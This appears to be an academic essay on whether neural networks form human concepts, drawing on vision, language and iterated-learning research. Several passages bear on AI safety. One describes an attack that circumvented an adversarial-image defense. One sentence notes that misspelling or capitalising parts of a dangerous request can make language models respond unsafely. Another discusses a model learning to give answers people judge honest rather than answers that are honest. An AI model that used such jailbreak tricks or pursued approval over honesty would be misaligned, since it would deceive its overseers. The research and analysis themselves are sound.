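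The other main argument for strong human biases is that children learn from so little language. Griffiths and colleagues give estimates of 10 million to 100 million words for human learners, compared with the trillions that language models read. Carruthers cites a count of between 3 million and 11 million words a year before the age of two, depending on the family. At the top of that range, hearing a trillion words would take about 90,000 years. Even these counts overstate what a toddler can use, because many of the words are overheard. In one type of experiment, adults watched silent videos of parents talking to toddlers, with a beep in place of one word, and had to guess it. They did better than chance on only a small proportion of the scenes.

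Griffiths and colleagues conclude that language models lack human-like biases, and they note that models trained on as many words as a child encounters have much less impressive linguistic abilities. This comparison supports only a limited conclusion, because a word count leaves out most of a child's experience. Children see and handle the things that people talk about, and adults respond to what they say. Networks trained on video from a child's point of view still lack strong symbolic abilities, so richer input has not yet closed the gap. But these networks cannot act or ask questions, as children can.

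The second reply is that networks can acquire biases. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small learning problems until it becomes good at new problems of the same kind. Griffiths and colleagues describe a network that should develop a shape bias if it practises on categories defined by shape, or a colour bias if the categories are defined by colour. Ordinary pretraining has a similar effect, since a trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. On this view, comparing a child with an untrained network is misleading, because a very long evolutionary history has shaped the child's starting point.

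The gap in data is still good evidence that people and untrained networks start with different biases, but it is weaker evidence that they end up with different concepts. The doubter needed 17 observations to become nearly certain of a hypothesis that the believer had accepted from the start, and after that the two would have agreed. A network's enormous amount of training text might likewise overcome its different starting biases, wherever the text contains evidence that distinguishes between the hypotheses.

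### Texture and adversarial images

The clearest evidence that networks settle on different hypotheses than people do comes from vision. In the late 2010s, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly went by shape and answered "cat", while the standard networks of the time mostly went by texture. As in the example of sweaters and shoes, the two cues usually went together in the training pictures, so training did little to favor one over the other. This is a real case of the green and grue problem, except that people and networks settled on different answers.

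The texture bias came partly from the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training pictures so that texture no longer indicated the right label, the same type of network relied mainly on shape. Another network, designed to imitate primate vision, also relied on texture. Many later and larger networks rely much more on shape, so the finding is mostly of historical interest, but it shows that a network's biases depend on its data as well as its design and can therefore vary between networks.

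Adversarial images have proved more persistent. An attacker makes one by changing a picture slightly, usually too faintly for people to notice, so that a network mislabels it. A person still sees a dog in the altered picture, but the network labels it "car". Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, point out that this weakness occurs in both small networks and large ones such as CLIP. A change designed to fool one network often fools others too, but it fools people much less.

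The comparison is somewhat biased against networks, because attackers usually have access to a network's weights and can calculate which change to each pixel would most increase its error, which nobody can do with a human brain. A similar search might find pictures that fool people. Even so, people and networks disagree about the existing pictures, and testing ordinary photographs would not have revealed these disagreements.

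Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to reduce the disagreement by making a network's input more like the eye's, which makes constant small movements and sees most of the scene blurred. They took pictures 32 pixels wide, made copies at 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarged the copies to full size, and added noise, small shifts, and changes of contrast and colour. The network classified the whole stack at once. They also combined the answers of the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the network label a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still responding to a dog. Their rule for combining answers limits the influence of any one layer that is very confident but wrong.

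They reported that this network, without training on adversarial images, correctly labelled about 72% of attacked pictures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The changes needed to alter the network's answer also often made sense to people. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes one attack that turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white parts as snow, and another that turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. The essay concludes that networks can learn human-like visual concepts from internet photographs if their design makes them consistent across scales.

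The claim of robustness did not hold up. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the standard attacks had failed for the wrong reason. An attacker normally follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the network's error. The random noise and the rule for combining layers made this direction nearly useless, even though damaging changes existed close by. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed their attack on a version of the network that simply averaged its layers' answers. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws, and then tried the resulting pictures on the original network. They obtained these accuracies with the published code:

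| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best attack designed for this network | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attack results come from 100 test pictures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Fort found that a bug in an earlier version of the re-evaluation allowed oversized changes to the pictures. The figures above come from the corrected version.

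Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed that a network will be hard to fool if its adversarial images usually make sense to people. Zhang and colleagues note that many robust networks have this property, but that a network can have it without being robust. Some of the changes their own attack found looked meaningful and others did not. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* does not mention the re-evaluation, which removes much of the support for its reading of this case. The multi-resolution design probably made the network's concepts more human in some respects, but many faint changes still fool the network and not people.

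Adversarial images show that networks and people have different concepts, but they do not show that innate structure is the reason. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspect that the cause is a difference in experience. A network learns from still pictures with one label each, while a person sees a cat move, turn and go in and out of the light. If they are right, a network with the same design and richer experience might do better on these images.

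### Aligning vision models with human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, looked for differences in how networks organise ordinary pictures. They asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three pictures. The pictures come from very different categories in the broad type of set, and from the same category in the fine type. In the boundary type, two pictures share a category and the third does not. The team then tested a range of vision models before and after training them to match human judgements.

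To get enough training data, Muttenthaler and colleagues first built a "teacher". They took one large vision model and adjusted its representations to predict human choices about the THINGS objects, including how uncertain people were. They then sorted a big collection of photographs into groups according to the teacher's representations and made new triplets, each with two pictures from one group and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability to each of the three possible choices. The other models, the "students", learned to match these probabilities by minimising

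Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a choice, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three choices. A penalty kept the students' weights close to their original values, so that they would not lose what they had already learned.

| Type of triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
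| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The models' scores could exceed the rate at which people agree with one another because the researchers compared the models with the majority choice, and individuals often depart from it.

Before the extra training, the best models were as good as people at picking out which of three pictures belonged to a different category from the other two. But on broad comparisons, one standard image classifier did hardly better than guessing. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds, while people group lizards with other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that this reflects the training objective. A classifier learns to tell dog breeds apart, which doesn't require placing dogs nearer to fish than to furniture.

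Even models trained on Ecoset, a collection of pictures designed to resemble what people see, still had severe difficulty matching human judgements. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that also handle text, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but clearly worse than the students. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that exposure to language does not automatically lead models to group pictures as people do.

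The extra training also changed the models in ways it did not directly target. The correlation between the models' uncertainty about broad triplets and the time people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5. When the models had to learn new classes from a single example of each, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Their accuracy on natural photographs that tend to fool networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. If human groupings were arbitrary quirks of the species, it would be odd for them to help with these tasks.

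The results support the argument about alien concepts in that they are strong evidence that training can leave a network with representations organised differently from people's, even when it recognises the same objects. But they also weaken it by showing that a moderate amount of human data can remove much of this difference, at least for everyday objects and the judgements of an average person. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that people's representations may vary across individuals and cultures, and that their method does not account for context.

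### Learning to learn without human judgements

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, ask why people organise what they see as they do. They hypothesise that it is because people constantly have to learn new distinctions from a few examples. A painter may care about an apple's colour, while a hungry person may care that it is a fruit, so useful representations have to support either distinction.

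To test this, they gave a network thousands of small learning tasks, made by splitting the internal activity of CLIP into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as "fabric items" or "small animals". In each task, the network saw a sequence of pictures and had to learn from feedback which ones had a given feature. It received the pictures through one of four existing vision models with fixed weights. The network could only reweight and mix that model's features in one learned step, and the researchers compared the features before and after this step.

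The reweighted features predicted people's odd-one-out choices better for all four models. On the three types of triplet used by Muttenthaler and colleagues, they did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the twelfth showed no clear difference. They also improved predictions of how people learned hidden category rules. In a task where people learned which of two pictures would bring a reward, the reweighted features improved predictions for two of the models and made no clear difference for the others. In brain scans of three people, they better predicted activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes.

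A second network, used as a control, trained on the same tasks but had a fixed output for each one, so it never had to work out which task it was doing. It usually matched people less well, which suggests that the pressure to learn new tasks quickly contributes something that exposure to the tasks alone does not. Training on tasks based on textures and parts of objects also usually led to a poorer match with people's choices than training on tasks based on whole concepts, although the scans showed no consistent difference.

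None of the training used human similarity judgements or brain data. This helps the empiricist case by suggesting that part of what looks like human bias could come from a general demand on any flexible learner. However, the tasks came from CLIP, which had learned from pictures with human-written captions, so human concepts had probably influenced the training through the choice of what to learn. Evolution could also have put the demand on people, in which case the resulting biases would be innate but not peculiar to humans.

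### Simplicity and goals

A critic of the argument could reply that the differences described so far between networks and people are small compared with their shared bias towards simplicity. Any learner that generalises well from real data has to favour simple hypotheses over needlessly complicated ones. People and neural networks both generalise well, so on this view both must have this bias and favour "green" over "grue".

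This is a reasonable answer to the most extreme version of the worry, because it explains why no image classifier learns a concept like "dog before a certain date, cat after it". But what counts as simple depends on what the learner can easily represent. For a network that classifies pictures from small patches, fur may well be a simpler cue than an animal's outline. Similarly, for someone whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", "green" and "blue" would be the more complex concepts.

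Some alignment researchers add that even if people and networks shared 99% of their biases, the shared biases would be the ones every successful learner needs, and these would not be enough to give an AI system the right goals. If people reward a system for answers they judge to be honest, it could learn the goal "give honest answers" or the goal "give answers that people judge to be honest", which differ in the same way as the direct translator and the human simulator in the diamond example. Both goals are simple, so a preference for simplicity might favour either one. A person raised to be honest may come to value honesty itself because of other biases, about other people or about approval, which a network might not have.

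Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, describes an agenda based on the related hope that if researchers understood how people learn trust and honesty, they might be able to get AI systems to learn them too. It lists the paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues among the agenda's results and estimates that the equivalent of about four people work on it full time. Grouping lizards with animals is very different from valuing honesty, so a method that gets a network to do the first may not get it to do the second.

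### The premise that remains open

The evidence supports the view that data can leave concepts underdetermined, and that networks and people often start from different biases. There is less evidence that innate biases determine which of the possible concepts people learn. The best-supported innate biases concern objects, agents and number, and they leave children much to learn about particular concepts.

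The remaining premise is that the data do not supply what the network lacks. In the vision experiments, human choices or captions may have supplied part of it. Written language might do the same on a much larger scale, because the people who wrote it chose which things to name and which differences to mention. A network could then start with biases very different from ours and still arrive at human concepts, but only where the text distinguishes those concepts from the alternatives. People rarely write down distinctions that they all take for granted.

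## How human-made data can carry human biases

Most of the data that networks learn from come from people, which makes it less plausible that data do not supply the biases a network lacks. That premise would be plausible if networks learned from a neutral record of the world, such as weather station readings. English has a word for dogs but none for "dogs and red mailboxes" because its speakers had a use for only the first category. People also decide what to photograph, how to label the photographs, and which steps of a computer program to name. If innate biases influence these decisions, a network that learns from the results could pick up some of the biases' effects without starting out with the biases. How much it picks up depends partly on how closely the data reflect the biases of the people who made them.

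### Iterated learning

Everyone learns a language from people who once had to learn it themselves. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modeled how this changes a language over many generations. In their model, the first learner hears some utterances, adopts a language that might have produced them, and produces new utterances for the next learner, who does the same. All the learners have the same prior and apply Bayes' rule to what they hear. Each then samples a language according to the resulting probabilities, so a learner who gives a language a probability of 0.9 adopts it 90% of the time.

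Suppose there are only two languages, A and B, and every learner gives A a prior of 0.7. Each learner hears one utterance, which matches the speaker's language with probability 0.8 and otherwise matches the other language. The probability that a learner then gives to A is:

- after an A-like utterance, (0.8 × 0.7)/(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.903
- after a B-like utterance, (0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.368

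Someone learning from an A speaker adopts A with probability 0.8 × 0.903 + 0.2 × 0.368, or about 0.80. Someone learning from a B speaker adopts A with probability 0.2 × 0.903 + 0.8 × 0.368, or about 0.48. Repeating the calculation down the chain gives the probability that each learner speaks A:

| | First speaker used A | First speaker used B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st learner | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2nd learner | 0.73 | 0.63 |
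| 3rd learner | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4th learner | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Both columns approach the prior, 0.7, because the prior affects the chain at every step, while the first speaker's language affects it only once.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that this happens for any number of languages and any amount of data, as long as learners can sometimes move from one language to another. If speakers are already distributed according to the prior p(h), the probability that the next learner adopts h is

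Σ p(h | d) p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

where the sums run over everything the learner might hear. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and every other distribution moves toward it. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the prediction with chains of people who each learned a mathematical function from the previous person's answers, and the chains settled on functions that reflected the learners' biases.

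If human languages had developed exactly like this, text would be an excellent source of human priors, because a network could learn the prior on A by counting how often people use A. But this result depends on learners sampling a language in proportion to its probability. If they always adopt the likelier language instead, learners in the example adopt whichever language the utterance matches, because the probability of A is 0.903 after an A-like utterance and 0.368 after a B-like one. A learner then adopts A with probability 0.8 after hearing an A speaker and 0.2 after hearing a B speaker, so A's long-run share is 0.5 and doesn't reflect the preference for A. The same is true for any prior on A between 0.5 and 0.8. With a prior above 0.8, A remains likelier even after a B-like utterance, so every learner adopts A.

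Learners who always choose the likelier language can also exaggerate a weak bias. Suppose languages A and B agree about half of all objects, and speakers make a mistake one time in 20. Half of what a learner hears then gives no clue about which language the speaker uses, so the learner relies on the prior. Under Griffiths and Kalish's formula, A ends up with a share of about 95% even if its prior is only 0.51. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, likewise conclude that weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate over repeated transmission. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, this matters for nativism because a pattern found in nearly every language need not come from a strong constraint in the mind.

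Learning is also only one influence on a language. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* points out that expressions spread if they are easy to pronounce or useful for communication, and that these advantages may have little to do with how people learn. Human biases very probably influence what people write, but nobody can infer the strength of a bias directly from the text.

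### Learning the categories without the bias

A network could inherit a human bias or just the categories that the bias helped produce, such as the set of things English speakers call "cup". A bias here is a tendency to sort new cases in a certain way. Young children, for example, have a shape bias, which means they tend to apply a new noun to objects of similar shape. A network might learn correctly what every noun in the dictionary covers and still apply a newly invented noun to objects of similar texture instead.

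In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) found a gap of this kind. They first collected patterns that people find natural. Each participant saw a grid of 16 red and white tiles with one tile hidden and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the grid. The next participant saw the completed grid with a different tile hidden. As in iterated learning, a chain of such guesses moves toward the patterns that people's priors favour, and Kumar and colleagues kept the 500 most frequent. They then trained a small network to fill in hidden tiles as people had, with over 99% accuracy, and used it to produce new grids. These had similar statistics to the human grids, including about the same number of red tiles.

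The grids were then used in a game where a player starts with one red tile showing and has to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human grids than on the machine-made ones. An artificial agent trained for a million rounds on only the human grids did better on the machine-made ones, which it had never seen. The agent had not acquired the human bias, even though the grids it trained on were products of that bias.

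Kumar and colleagues then gave the agent a second task. While playing, it also had to predict a numerical summary of some description of the hidden grid. The kind of description made a large difference:

| What the agent also predicted | Grids it did better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made |
| The grid itself | No clear difference |
| An automatic list of the red tiles' positions | Machine-made |
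| Descriptions written by people | Human |
| Drawing programs made from basic steps | No clear difference |
| Drawing programs with reusable parts | Human |

People's descriptions were shorter than the automatic lists because they used ideas such as lines, letters and a "U shape". Predicting these descriptions as a second task made the agent better at the human grids and worse at the machine-made ones. A general improvement in skill would not explain both changes.

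The drawing programs complicate this finding because a system called DreamCoder wrote them, not people. DreamCoder searched for short programs that would draw each grid, and in one version it also saved frequently repeated pieces as new commands. Some of these commands matched ideas in people's descriptions, including the U shape. Finding compact descriptions of the grids was therefore enough to give the agent a more human bias, without human words. However, the grids themselves came from people's guesses, so the experiment does not show that compression leads to human concepts whatever the data.

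The experiment is also very small. A grid of 16 tiles is much simpler than anything people would want an AI system to understand, and Kumar and colleagues measured the bias by a single difference in performance. But they show that explanations of examples can convey a bias that the examples alone do not. This is encouraging for networks that learn from text, since text contains many explanations.

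### Putting a prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths deliberately tried to transfer a bias to a neural network. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Their Bayesian prior gave a higher probability to languages that need fewer building blocks to define. They drew a language from this prior, trained a copy of their network on some of its strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better, and repeated the process with thousands of languages. The network received only data generated from the prior, not the prior itself.

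McCoy and Griffiths tested the specially trained network on 56 languages it had not encountered. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program that reasons over explicit rules, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian program. The special training also helped somewhat with English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, then measured their perplexity on new sentences, where a lower score means better prediction. With all the data, the two scored almost the same, 19.67 for the specially trained network and 19.75 for the ordinary one. With smaller versions of the networks and one thirty-second of the data, the scores were 51.2 and 57.4. This is roughly what one would expect, since a useful bias should matter most when data are scarce.

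It is less clear that the network acquired the prior McCoy and Griffiths intended. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) repeated the procedure with collections of languages that did not favour simplicity, and the networks did just as well. In some cases, practising on a single language helped as much as practising on 5,000. If the procedure transferred a prior over languages, a network that had practised on only one should be biased towards that language and do very badly on others. Goodale and colleagues think the network instead acquires useful mechanisms, especially a way of counting. When they used a type of network that cannot easily count, the benefit disappeared.

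*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that McCoy and Griffiths's procedure gives a network a good starting point, whereas a prior continues to influence a learner for as long as it learns. When there were few examples of a test language, McCoy and Griffiths trained their network on them for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it got better at its training strings and worse at new ones, which a Bayesian learner would normally resist.

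They also tested longer strings. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network correctly predicted the end of the string for up to 38 As, but beyond that it predicted the end too soon. After 100,000 examples, it was correct for up to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the rule, which works for any length. The original evaluation missed this difference because it considered only the 25 most frequent strings, on which the network scored perfectly.

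This criticism seems right about the prior but may be a little harsh about the network, which went well beyond the strings it had seen. A person would probably also lose count around 40 As, but would still know the rule. McCoy and Griffiths showed that data from a biased source can make a network learn much faster. Inheriting the bias would require the network to generalise as the source would in cases far from the data, which they did not show.

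### What pretraining may have transferred

Pretraining may have given language models human biases, although nobody designed it to do so. In their 2025 paper on symbols, Griffiths and colleagues argue that a pretrained network can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from an untrained network of the same design. Untrained networks often rely on shallow cues and fail to combine familiar parts in new ways, while pretrained ones do much better. Griffiths and colleagues connect the change to the training data. Natural language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, in which rules combine a limited set of elements into endless new expressions, and a network can predict such data better by behaving as if it followed the rules.

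Large pretrained networks have also seen far more data of every kind, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the symbols. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether a network needs extensive experience with symbolic systems to develop these abilities. A bias toward rules is also not necessarily a human bias. Any intelligent species would presumably find arithmetic useful, so a network could get much better at symbolic reasoning without its concepts becoming much more human. Some differences from people clearly remain. Griffiths and colleagues note that misspelling or capitalising parts of a dangerous request can lead a language model to respond unsafely.

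Griffiths and colleagues used the example of dolphins in 2010 to argue that a network cannot easily reorganise itself in response to a sentence. This was a fair criticism of the canary network, which could not take sentences as input. A current language model that reads in its prompt that some unfamiliar animal is a mammal can immediately infer that it feeds its young on milk, without any change to its weights. It may have learned to do this because its training text contains so many people telling one another things and drawing conclusions from them. But the sentence affects the model's answers only while it remains in the prompt, and changing the weights requires more training, whereas a child who is told about dolphins still remembers the next day.

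Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used iterated learning to look for inherited priors more directly. They gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked the same question about a new man of that age. After several rounds, the predictions should follow the model's prior on lifespans, for the same reason that the chain of learners above settled on 0.7. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds for each of several topics.

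The resulting priors resembled those that other researchers had found in people. The lifespan result is not very surprising, because people write a lot about how long other people live, and GPT-4 could have learned the facts. In the coin experiment, GPT-4 saw the outcomes of ten flips and estimated the proportion of heads, and Zhu and Griffiths used the estimate to generate the next ten flips. The estimates drifted toward all heads or all tails, as they do with people. Real coins land heads about half the time, so this prior looks more like an inherited bias than a fact about coins that GPT-4 read.

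There are two reasons for caution. First, Zhu and Griffiths could compare GPT-4 with people only by eye for coins and for cause and effect, because the human results were available only as charts. Second, the method assumes that the model samples its answers, as the learners in the proof do. If learners always choose the most likely answer instead, the chain can settle on something quite different from the prior, as in the example with two languages. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the sampling assumption and proposes a way to tell whether a model is sampling or choosing deterministically.

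*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) found that language supplied concepts more readily than it supplied human preferences among them. It calls natural language "a vast reservoir of human concepts", but reports that an unmodified language model was not effective at inductive reasoning. The method that worked was to consider hypotheses in ordinary language and adjust the prior over them to fit human judgements. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the finding about unmodified models may be out of date. Fitting the prior to human judgements is still a useful suggestion for developers, because a fairly small number of judgements might supply preferences that a large amount of text leaves unclear.

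### What text leaves out

Recipe writers rarely tell cooks to remove the shells from eggs, because they expect every cook to know. Similarly, people have less reason to mention a bias the more widely it is shared, so text may be least explicit about the biases that everyone has.

Grammar has examples too. English speakers can turn "The judge and the spy will visit the banker" into "Who will the judge and the spy visit?", but they can't turn "The judge will visit the spy and the banker" into "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" McCoy and Griffiths point out that the second question would rarely be needed in conversation, yet English speakers reliably learn that it is wrong. A network could predict ordinary text very well without learning this rule, because it so seldom makes a difference. Researchers therefore have to test for it with pairs of sentences written for the purpose.

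Learners can draw conclusions from what people leave out. In their 2010 paper, Griffiths and colleagues describe experiments in which young children generalised a new word more narrowly when someone had picked the examples from the things the word covers than when the examples had come up by accident. If the word covered all animals, a person choosing examples of it would probably not choose three dogs. A network can similarly learn something from the fact that a certain kind of sentence never occurs in a trillion words. But people have more than one reason for not writing a sentence. Hardly anyone writes that eggs go into a cake with their shells on, because it is false, or that they go in without them, because it is obvious. Video of someone baking would show which is true, but it would help less with unstated assumptions about what people mean or want.

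Even a complete record of what people say would be compatible with many priors. Suppose the two languages in the earlier example now agree about 21% of objects, with one utterance in five still mismatched. Learners who sample and have a prior of 0.7 on A will give A a long-run share of 70%. Learners who always choose the likelier language will produce the same share with any prior on A between 0.5 and 0.8. If a network learns only how common each language is, that information can't determine which kind of learner produced the text or how strongly they preferred A. The network can match the text perfectly either way. The difference would show if the people and the network both had to choose based on weaker evidence.

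Text records many occasions when people extended an old concept to something new. For example, someone called a small pointing device with a trailing cord a mouse, and other people immediately saw why. A network trained on thousands of such decisions has evidence about how people extend concepts in general. But the people who made those decisions did not all have the same priors, and some groups wrote far more of the text than others, which matters especially for moral judgements. The text also covers only cases that people have already had to decide, and an advanced AI system may create many new ones.

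## The argument that learning from experience gives AI human concepts

Written out in steps, the emergentist inference about AI is:

1. Human concepts emerge from the statistics of experience.
2. A network trained on human data meets the same statistics.
3. Its learning process is similar enough to a person's.
4. So the network forms the same concepts.

McClelland and colleagues wrote about people, so their work bears mainly on the claim that human concepts emerge from experience. The premises about AI need separate evidence. It is also unclear how similar an AI's experience must be to a human's for it to form the same concepts. A network could miss much of what a child experiences and still form the human concept of a canary, if the missing experiences don't affect that concept.

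### How categories emerge in a small network

Rogers and McClelland's canary network has one input unit for each item, such as "canary" or "oak", and one for each relation, such as "can". The item's unit activates a layer that represents the item. This layer and the relation's unit then feed into a second layer, which activates units for properties such as "fly" and "grow". The weights start out small and random, so at first every item produces nearly the same activity.

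Canaries and salmon can both move, so an adjustment that helps the network complete "canary can" usually helps with "salmon can" too. Training therefore changes the network's representations of the two animals in similar ways. Oaks and roses need different outputs, so training moves their representations in another direction, and animals and plants separate early. Birds and fish separate later, as training reduces the smaller errors that remain.

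The network can group the same items differently depending on the relation. When the relation is "can", for example, all the plants have similar representations in the second layer, because all they can do is grow. The network can also learn to rely more on shape in one domain and more on colour in another. McClelland and colleagues point out that other researchers had cited patterns like these as evidence that children need innate, domain-specific constraints.

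Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, add an argument from reading and counting. Both skills roughly follow rules, but evolution probably did not prepare people for alphabets, and some cultures have no counting system. People must therefore learn these rule-like skills, and Rogers and McClelland see no reason they could not learn others the same way. This is a good reply to the claim that rule-like behaviour requires innate rules. But most children need lessons to read and none to keep track of objects, so the comparison does not show that reading and object tracking have the same origin.

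### Why the network learns broad categories first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has an input layer for the item, a hidden layer, and an output layer for the item's properties. Each unit only adds up its weighted inputs, so the network computes y = W₂W₁x, where x is the item, y is the list of predicted properties, and W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights.

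The training data are a table of items and their properties. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items, such as animals versus plants, to the properties that vary with it. Its strength, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for. During training, the network's own version of the mode grows from a small starting value a₀ towards s:

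a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here t is time and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. The formula means that a grows at a rate of 2a(s − a)/τ. Growth is slow at first because a is tiny. Each set of weights can improve only to the extent that the other already carries some of the mode. Growth then speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. The mode reaches half its final strength at

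t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, and the network learns strong modes first.

An example from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*, has four items and five properties. They can be scored like this:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can move | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
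| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The animal–plant mode has a strength of √5, or about 2.24. There are three other modes, one for birds versus fish, one for trees versus flowers, and one that all four items share, and each has a strength of 1. If every mode starts at 0.001, the animal–plant mode reaches half strength after about 1.7τ and the others after about 3.5τ. The network's outputs change as follows:

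| | After 1τ | After 2.5τ | After 5τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal–plant mode, share of full strength | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Bird–fish mode, share of full strength | 1% | 13% | 96% |
| Output for "canary can fly" | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Output for "salmon can fly" | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

After 2.5τ, the network separates animals from plants but hardly separates the canary from the salmon, so it partly predicts that salmon can fly. Nothing in the data supports this, and the error disappears once the bird–fish mode grows. Saxe and colleagues compare it to mistakes that children make without being taught them, such as believing that worms have bones.

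The order of learning depends on the network's design as well as the data. Without a hidden layer, each mode grows as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so all the modes reach half strength at the same time. Saxe and colleagues prove that such a network never passes through an error like the flying salmon. The hidden layer is a very general bias, of a kind that emergentists accept, but even in this tiny example the data alone do not produce the childlike pattern.

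### What the linear model leaves out

Saxe and colleagues say that their model captures very little of what people do with concepts. It cannot change its answer with the context, so unlike Rogers and McClelland's network, it cannot regroup the plants when the relation is "can". It also does not capture how people work out causes, understand what others believe, or keep track of who did what to whom. Many concepts that matter for alignment depend on these abilities. Deception, for instance, involves one person causing another to believe something false.

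The model also starts from a table that someone has filled in. Suppose the table had two more properties, "is brightly coloured" and "fits in a hand", with the canary and the rose scored 1 on both and the salmon and the oak scored −1. The mode that groups the canary with the rose would then have a strength of 3, making it stronger than the animal–plant mode, so the network would learn it first.

The statistics of experience depend on which features a learner registers, so two learners in the same room could learn from different statistics. An infant's senses and attention presumably determine which features it registers at first, and nativists can reasonably say that evolution shaped both. This makes the claim that human concepts emerge from statistics weaker than it sounds, though it does not refute it.

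### Whether text contains the same statistics

A network that reads about canaries never meets one, but text turns out to contain much of the same broad-to-narrow structure. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured how often words occur near each other. If P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i)P(j) is what it would be if they were independent, their measure is

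M = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / {½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]}

which is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that keep company. Nava and Wyart compared M with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Closer words had higher values. "Tree" occurs near "plant" more than it occurs near "organism", for example.

They then proved that if M is positive and falls steadily with distance in a regular tree of words, its strongest patterns separate the broad branches first, then the narrower ones. They found this arrangement in word2vec, an older program that represents words by their neighbours in text, and in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. Among words for living things, one strong pattern separated animals from plants, and the next ones separated birds from fish and flowers from trees.

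This helps the emergentist argument because it shows how a network could learn a human taxonomy from text without machinery built for taxonomies. It also partly answers the problem of the table, since the people who wrote the text had already decided which features to mention. But the result is about averages over many pairs of words, and Nava and Wyart excluded words with more than one meaning in their set. "Dolphin" presumably occurs near "fish" and "sea" quite often, so a network could get the overall arrangement right and still put the dolphin in the wrong place.

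Text also differs from a child's experience in amount and in kind:

| | A young child | A language model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 million to 100 million | 1 trillion to 10 trillion |
| Senses | Sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell | Text, and for some models images or sound |
| Action | Handles things and sees what happens | None |
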